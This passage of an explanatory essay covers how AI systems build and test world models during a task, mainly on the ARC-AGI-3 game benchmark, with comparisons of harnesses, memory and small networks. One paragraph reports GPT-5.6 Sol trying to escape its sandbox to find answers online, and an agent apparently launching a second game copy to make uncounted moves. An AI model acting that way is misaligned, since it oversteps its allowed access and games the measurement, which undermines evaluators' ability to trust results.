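Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracle sidesteps the problem of finding a relevant memory, which is harder in some cases than in others. A simple text search for "Aristotle" would find the sentence needed to answer "Who taught Aristotle?" The fortress story and the tumour problem have almost no words in common, so a text search based on one would miss the other. In one version of the maze task, the researchers had to select episodes that came from the same maze, included the target object and started near the agent's current position. A real retriever would have to learn that these features matter.

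The oracle's results are therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly with a relevant memory and 5% without one. If its retriever finds the right memory 60% of the time, accuracy falls to 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 5% = 59%. Retrieving irrelevant examples can also do harm. In Lampinen's reversal experiment, they slightly lowered accuracy even on questions in the direction the model had learned.

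A wrongly inferred context can persist despite contrary evidence. Suppose a person is 99% sure that a crate contains full cartons, but the cartons are nearly empty. If each lift gives the same feedback as before, with a likelihood of 0.1 for full cartons and 0.6 for nearly empty ones, the person will still be 94% sure after the first lift and 73% sure after the second. The probability will fall below half, to 31%, only after the third. Until then, most of the correction goes to the memory for full cartons, which was already accurate, so the mistake will also affect later lifts of cartons that really are full.

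COIN limits the immediate damage by averaging over contexts. This works for forces because an intermediate force is often a reasonable compromise, but it doesn't work for every decision. For example, a driver who is unsure whether to pass an obstacle on the left or the right can't safely average the two.

Developers can avoid some retrieval at the time of use by working out useful inferences during training, but they then have to guess which questions will come up. Relying on retrieval postpones that guess but makes the later search harder. Lampinen and colleagues expect systems to need several partly overlapping methods. A model that proposes several possibilities and checks each one depends less on its first guess, but Chaudhry and colleagues found that models were often unreliable at checking facts against their own memory.

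## Building and testing a model during the task

Contextual inference works when a system already has a suitable memory or skill. If it has none, it can build a new model of the situation from its first observations, use the model to predict what will happen next, and revise it when a prediction fails. This is a better check than a language model comparing a fact with its own memory, because the system can observe whether its prediction was right.

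Systems that build and test a model during the task made rapid progress in 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come without stated rules or goals. Researchers disagree about whether explicit models, better memory or stronger training explains most of this progress.

### Learning a rule from a few examples

In program induction, a system searches for a program that could have produced the examples it has seen. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum applied this to handwriting in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015). Their method, Bayesian program learning, describes a character as pen strokes and the relations among them. Given one image of an unfamiliar character, it infers which strokes probably produced the image, and can then recognise the character in other people's handwriting about as accurately as humans do. The researchers had designed its model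 of pen strokes and fitted it to other alphabets, so the method was limited to drawn characters.

Test-time training changes a network's parameters while it works on a problem. Researchers have often tried it on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* explains the first two versions. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after some hidden change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, but the rules use only concepts that nearly everyone has, such as movement and counting. Most people can solve most of the puzzles, and the median attempt takes 2.3 minutes.

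A program that uses test-time training treats a puzzle's pairs as a small training set. If there are three pairs, applying eight combinations of rotation and reflection, each with ten colour swaps, to both grids of each pair gives 3 × 8 × 10 = 240 examples. The program briefly trains the network on these, then uses it to fill in the new grid. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, gave Akyürek and colleagues an award in 2024 for a paper on the method. It says that adapting to the puzzles at test time also helped produce the top competition scores in 2024 and 2025.

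### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with short interactive games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, explain that a player receives a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colours and a list of permitted actions. The player isn't told what the objects are, what the actions do or what the goal is, and has to discover all of this by acting.

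The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions a player uses on each level with a human baseline. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the baseline as an upper-median person playing the game for the first time. A player who matches it on every level of every game scores 100%. An action that only tests a hypothesis counts as much as one that makes progress, so experimenting can lower a player's score.

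Later levels carry more weight in the score. In one six-level game, a run that cleared five levels scored 71.43, and in another, a run that cleared only the first scored 4.76. Both scores fit weights that rise from 1 for the first level to 6 for the last, because (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) / 21 = 71.43% and 1 / 21 = 4.76%. With these weights, the last level counts as much as the first three together.

People can solve all the games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records of play that the average tester scored 48%.

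Anyone can play 25 of the games online. ARC Prize keeps others hidden and uses a "semi-private" set of them for its official scores. The public games seem easier. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on them and 7.78% on the semi-private set.

### Scores during 2026

ARC Prize tests models in a standard harness, which shows the model its earlier observations and visible replies and drops the oldest when they no longer fit in the context window. The model can write notes to itself in its replies, but the harness discards its private reasoning after each action. A second harness, the provider adapter, keeps that reasoning and summarises old turns (compaction) instead of dropping them.

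| Model | Month reported | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.51% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | August | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |

Zeng and colleagues report the first two scores. The Opus 5 score is from 新智元's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), and the December scores are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

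The early models failed in ways that resemble poor transfer. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 playthroughs. Some models identified what an action did in one place but didn't infer the general rule. Others misapplied ideas from familiar games, or finished a level without learning anything that helped on the next.

GPT-6 Astra did much better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. Astra turned unfamiliar games into "compact symbolic world models", writing their mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to track the state of play and plan its moves. This is consistent with explicit models being helpful, but it doesn't alone show that Astra scored well because of them.

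The benefit of extra reasoning also depended on the harness. In the standard harness, Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, it was already 98.4% at medium effort. A likely explanation is that, without its earlier reasoning, Astra had to work the game out again every turn, which takes more thought.

### How Schema builds a model

Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, makes the construction of a model explicit. It organises the language model's work into a loop without changing its parameters. Suppose a game shows a blue square, grey walls, a yellow dot and a red bar, and offers four actions.

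1. **Identify objects and state.** The language model proposes that the blue cells form one object and that its position is part of the game's state. Zeng and colleagues call this state grounding.
2. **Write the mechanism as a program.** The fourth action has moved the square one cell to the right three times, so the model writes a rule that adds one to the square's column.
3. **Check the program against the past.** The program replays every recorded move. It predicts that the square moved right on a turn when it actually stayed beside a grey cell, so the model adds a rule that grey cells block movement.
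4. **Plan.** Four actions allow 4¹⁰, or about a million, sequences of ten moves. The program can search many of them without spending an action in the real game, and it finds a route to the yellow dot, which may be the goal.
5. **Act and revise.** When the square reaches the dot, the level continues but the red bar disappears. The program didn't predict this, so the model adds a rule that the dot opens the bar, then plans a route through the gap.

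*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes a similar system in which a checking program compares each predicted grid with the real one and stops the rest of the plan if they differ. A false rule then wastes a few actions instead of a long series.

More than one program will usually fit a short history. The principle of minimum description length favours the program with the smallest value of:

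L(program) + L(observations | program)

The first term is the program's length in bits, and the second is the length of the extra information needed to reproduce the observations. Suppose a player has recorded 50 moves. A table that lists each result separately, at 10 bits per move, takes 500 bits. A general rule of 80 bits with two 10-bit exceptions takes 100, and it also predicts the results of moves the player hasn't tried. If a length of *n* bits stands for a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, the program with the shortest total also has the highest posterior probability under Bayes' rule. Rodionov's system repeatedly prompts the agent to replace special cases with shared rules, but doesn't calculate these lengths.

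On the public games, Schema scored 98.98% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Second attempts helped, since Schema replayed any game on which it scored below 80, using a stronger model or more reasoning effort, and the higher score counted. Another system that writes its model as code scored 100 on all 25 public games, according to *Memento 3* (2026).

### Whether the model has to be a program

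*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* gives a good reason to write rules as code. A computer can run the code against the recorded moves and find any disagreement, which it can't do with rules written in prose.

Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested how much this matters by comparing four versions of the same agent on the public games. The textual version only had to keep a written description of each game. The executable version also had to maintain a program that simulated the game. The simplification version added regular prompts to make that program simpler and more general. The verification version added a requirement that the program reproduce every recorded grid exactly, along with templates and checking programs to help.

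| Model and reasoning effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The verification version always scored highest, beating the textual version by 2 to 13 points, but it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many cost-weighted tokens. Simply requiring a simulator made GPT-5.5 worse, perhaps because maintaining the program took effort away from the game. The average across the four versions rose from 34 in the top row to 73 in the bottom row, a larger difference than any between versions in the same row.

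In a follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the textual version cleared every level and scored 95.97, compared with 98.77 for the verification version. It used 41% fewer actions in total than the human baseline. Maintaining a simulator was therefore unnecessary for this model on these games.

All four versions used a model, however. The textual agent had to write down its account of the game, and it could run short programs when they seemed useful. The comparison shows that an explicit model doesn't have to be a complete simulator, not that explicit models are unimportant.

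*Tycho* (2026) compares three ways of maintaining a world model with having no world model. The best of the three scored 9.4 points higher than having no model, with a 95% interval from 4.0 to 15.8. The other two scored 6.3 and 4.0 points higher, but their intervals included zero. A model seems to help if the system manages it well, but by much less than would be needed to explain the gap between the spring and autumn scores.

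Agents also build models without being told to. 新智元 reports that the developer Jeremy Berman gave Opus 5 a coding environment, a command for taking actions and a log of the game so far. Opus 5 scored 96.2% on the public games and wrote 269 programs, including code for reading the grid in all 25 games, search functions in 23 and playable simulators in nine. A search function requires at least a partial model of what moves do, so Opus 5 probably used partial models in most games and complete ones only where they were worth the effort.

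GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.7% with the same setup, using about three times as many actions. In seven of 25 sessions, Sol also tried to escape its sandbox and look for answers online. Such attempts can spoil this kind of experiment, and Rodionov's early tests had similar problems. One agent probably started a second copy of a game to try moves that wouldn't be counted. Rodionov later removed the benchmark's name from the agent's environment and blocked web searches and second copies of games.

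### What memory contributes

OpenAI attributes much of Sol's early failure to the standard harness. The harness kept Sol's past moves and short notes but discarded the reasoning behind them, and it eventually discarded the oldest moves too. At one character per cell, its limit of 175,000 characters has room for about 42 grids of 64 × 64 cells, and some levels take people hundreds of actions.

OpenAI changed both settings, so Sol kept its earlier reasoning and the harness summarised old turns. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the two changes.

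In *When the harness decides success*, Lencevicius (2026) tried to separate the effects by testing Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games. The table shows the model's mean scores.

| Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Earlier reasoning kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Yes | No | 9.2 |
| Summarised | Yes | No | 63.1 |
| Summarised | No | No | 36.3 |
| Summarised | No | Yes | 71.8 |

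Summarising old turns closed 86% of the gap between the first and last rows, even though the harness still discarded the model's reasoning. Good notes may therefore replace much of that reasoning. But each score comes from only one run per game, and two runs of the first setup on the same game scored 58 and 18. Lencevicius also chose games on which the adapter was known to help a lot.

A controlled experiment by Lencevicius shows more clearly when memory matters. A small OpenAI model, gpt-6-luna, learned a fact, continued with other steps and then had to pick the fact from ten options. After the harness dropped the fact, the model was right every time if it could look the fact up again, but in only 7.5% of trials, close to chance, if it couldn't. In ARC-AGI-3, a model can often recover a forgotten rule only by taking more actions.

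Memory and explicit models are hard to separate because a good summary of a game is itself a compact model of it. A record of 42 grids fills the available space, but the rule "the square moves one cell and stops at grey" takes one line, so a good summary keeps the rule and omits most of the grids. Retained reasoning may contain such rules too, in which case part of the gain from better memory is also a gain from modelling.

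*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) found that instructions for building a world model and a dedicated memory system work best together. With GPT-5.5, an agent that had both scored 50.2%. An agent with the same instructions but plain text files instead of the memory system scored 38.4%, and one with the memory system but different instructions scored 41.7%.

An agent can also keep the whole history outside its context and search it when necessary. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical report, calls context management a central challenge and describes an early harness from Duke University that used Python for this. The harness solved three public games in about as many actions as people needed. The makers of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, cite research in which this method scored about as well as Schema with 17–24% as many billed tokens. Alexis Fox and colleagues won first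 place in ARC Prize's 2026 paper competition for a system of this type. The method resembles episodic retrieval, but the search is easier because every record comes from the game in progress.

### What stronger models contribute

The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, draws a sharper division between the two than the scores at maximum reasoning effort support.

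| | Standard harness | Reasoning kept and history summarised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Changing the model raised scores more than changing the harness did. The harness change added 25 points for Sol and 36 for Astra. Switching from Sol to Astra added 49 points in the standard harness and 60 in the other, even though Astra played the semi-private games, on which Sol had done worse.

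This still doesn't explain what made Astra better. It may reason more reliably in general, or it may have learned from games of the same type. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, the pseudonymous author mvakde argues that language models improved on the earlier puzzles mainly through later stages of training, probably on large numbers of artificial puzzles. One piece of evidence is that models that had done well on ARC-AGI-1 did badly on ARC-AGI-2 when it appeared. A general ability to find rules should have carried over.

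The same could be true of ARC-AGI-3. Keeping games hidden prevents a model from memorising their solutions, but not from practising on similar games. Results on the public games are more doubtful, since GPT-5.5 and Sol both came out after those games were available. Rodionov's precautions made it harder for an agent to recognise the benchmark by name, but the agent could still recognise a game by its appearance.

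The competition for teams outside the major laboratories provides some counterevidence. Its entries must run offline with models whose parameters anyone can download. Tufa Labs won in December with 72.56%, more than Astra's score in the standard harness three months earlier, though the hidden games may have been different.

Tufa Labs had won a prize earlier in the year with a system called the Duck, which ARC Prize describes. The Duck used a downloadable model with 27 billion parameters and let it write and run code. It also carried forward a structured note on how the game works, what the goal and actions seem to be, and which questions remain open. Tufa Labs found that the system did worse with specially designed tools and better when it improvised. A weaker model can evidently achieve a lot with a suitable harness, which doesn't need to prescribe every step of the modelling.

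The largest measured gains came from stronger models, and memory determined how much of their ability the scores reflected. Requiring an explicit simulator added less. But Astra's rules and Opus 5's programs suggest that stronger models do better partly because they build explicit models of the task unprompted. Measuring how much this ability matters would require preventing a model from writing rules or code while leaving its memory intact, which none of these comparisons did.

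### Small networks and symbolic search

Large language models bring so much prior knowledge to a puzzle that it is hard to tell what building a model during the task adds. This is easier to see in much smaller systems.

mvakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half for 67 cents. Its training set included the example pairs of the test puzzles but not their answers. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2, without writing an explicit program or learning from any text.

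Removing one component at a time showed what the network's score on ARC-AGI-1 depended on. The network scored only 20% when trained on each puzzle separately, so training across puzzles must have taught it a good deal. It scored 24% without a learned code identifying the puzzle, which works much like a context label. It also scored 24% when each cell's position was encoded in one dimension instead of three. Adapting to the puzzles therefore worked well only when the network learned across puzzles and used a representation suited to grids.

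ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* ran similar tests on HRM, another small network, which scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1. Replacing HRM's unusual two-level architecture with an ordinary transformer of similar size made little difference. Repeatedly refining the answer mattered much more, especially during training. mvakde doubts that the repetition is necessary, because the 67-cent network reached similar scores without it.

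Case and Danger's AlexNot searches for short programs that turn each "before" grid into its "after" grid. It starts with a varied set of candidate programs, alters them and keeps the ones that best compress the examples. Hand-written pattern detectors for basic concepts guide the search, and the system has no neural network. AlexNot scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public test puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle.

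Explicit model-fitting can therefore solve some new puzzles with no training data, but the search misses most of them. Combined with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025 with a score of 24.03%, AlexNot reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. The higher combined score suggests that the two systems solved partly different puzzles, although the two scores may come from different sets of hidden puzzles.

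Trained networks later scored much higher. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the 2026 leaderboard. In December, Yi-Chia Chen, competing under the name Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 competition with 91.25% on the private puzzles. Three other teams also passed the 85% target in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*. Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, but doesn't say how much each contributed to the winning entry.

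### Model-building and projection

Schema and Guerin's projection both use an explicit model to interpret raw data, but they differ in several ways.

| | Projection | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the model | A concept the system already has | A new program for each game |
| Choice of concept | Left open | The language model proposes it |
| Use of the model | Finds which data could be its parts | Predicts the result of each action |
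| Test of the fit | How well the parts and their relations match | Whether the program reproduces the recorded moves |
| New evidence | Not part of the definition | The system can act to obtain it |

The new programs still depend on old concepts. A language model that writes a rule for walls or keys has encountered both many times in its training, and it applies those concepts to coloured cells that may look nothing like them. This is close to what Guerin calls novel projection, such as using a frying pan as a hammer.

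Projection proper occurs if the rules also help decide which cells belong together. Suppose a program treats a blue block and a green block as separate objects, then repeatedly fails because the green one moves whenever the blue one does. The language model could regroup them as a single object with two colours. How well the whole explanation works would then determine what its parts are. Schema's scores don't measure the effect of this step separately, since every version of Schema was free to change its first grouping.

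The ARC-AGI-3 agents draw many candidate concepts from their broad training, and they can reject the bad ones by testing them in the game. The earlier models' failures show that both steps are necessary. Those models applied rules from familiar games where they didn't fit, and often failed to notice.

Checking a rule against past moves also helps expose false matches in a way that a single image can't. A viewer can see a face in a cliff indefinitely, but a false rule about a moving square will probably fail within a few turns. However, a rule can fit every past move and still fail on the next level. An agent can also persist with a bad idea. In one of Rodionov's discarded runs, an agent with the full set of checks spent 1,008 actions on a level with a human baseline of 61.

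Rodionov's verifier can require all 4,096 cells to match because, in these games, the same action in the same state always produces the same grid. A robot's camera rarely produces the same image twice, even when nothing important has changed. A physical version of Schema would therefore need rules for how close a prediction must be and which differences to ignore.
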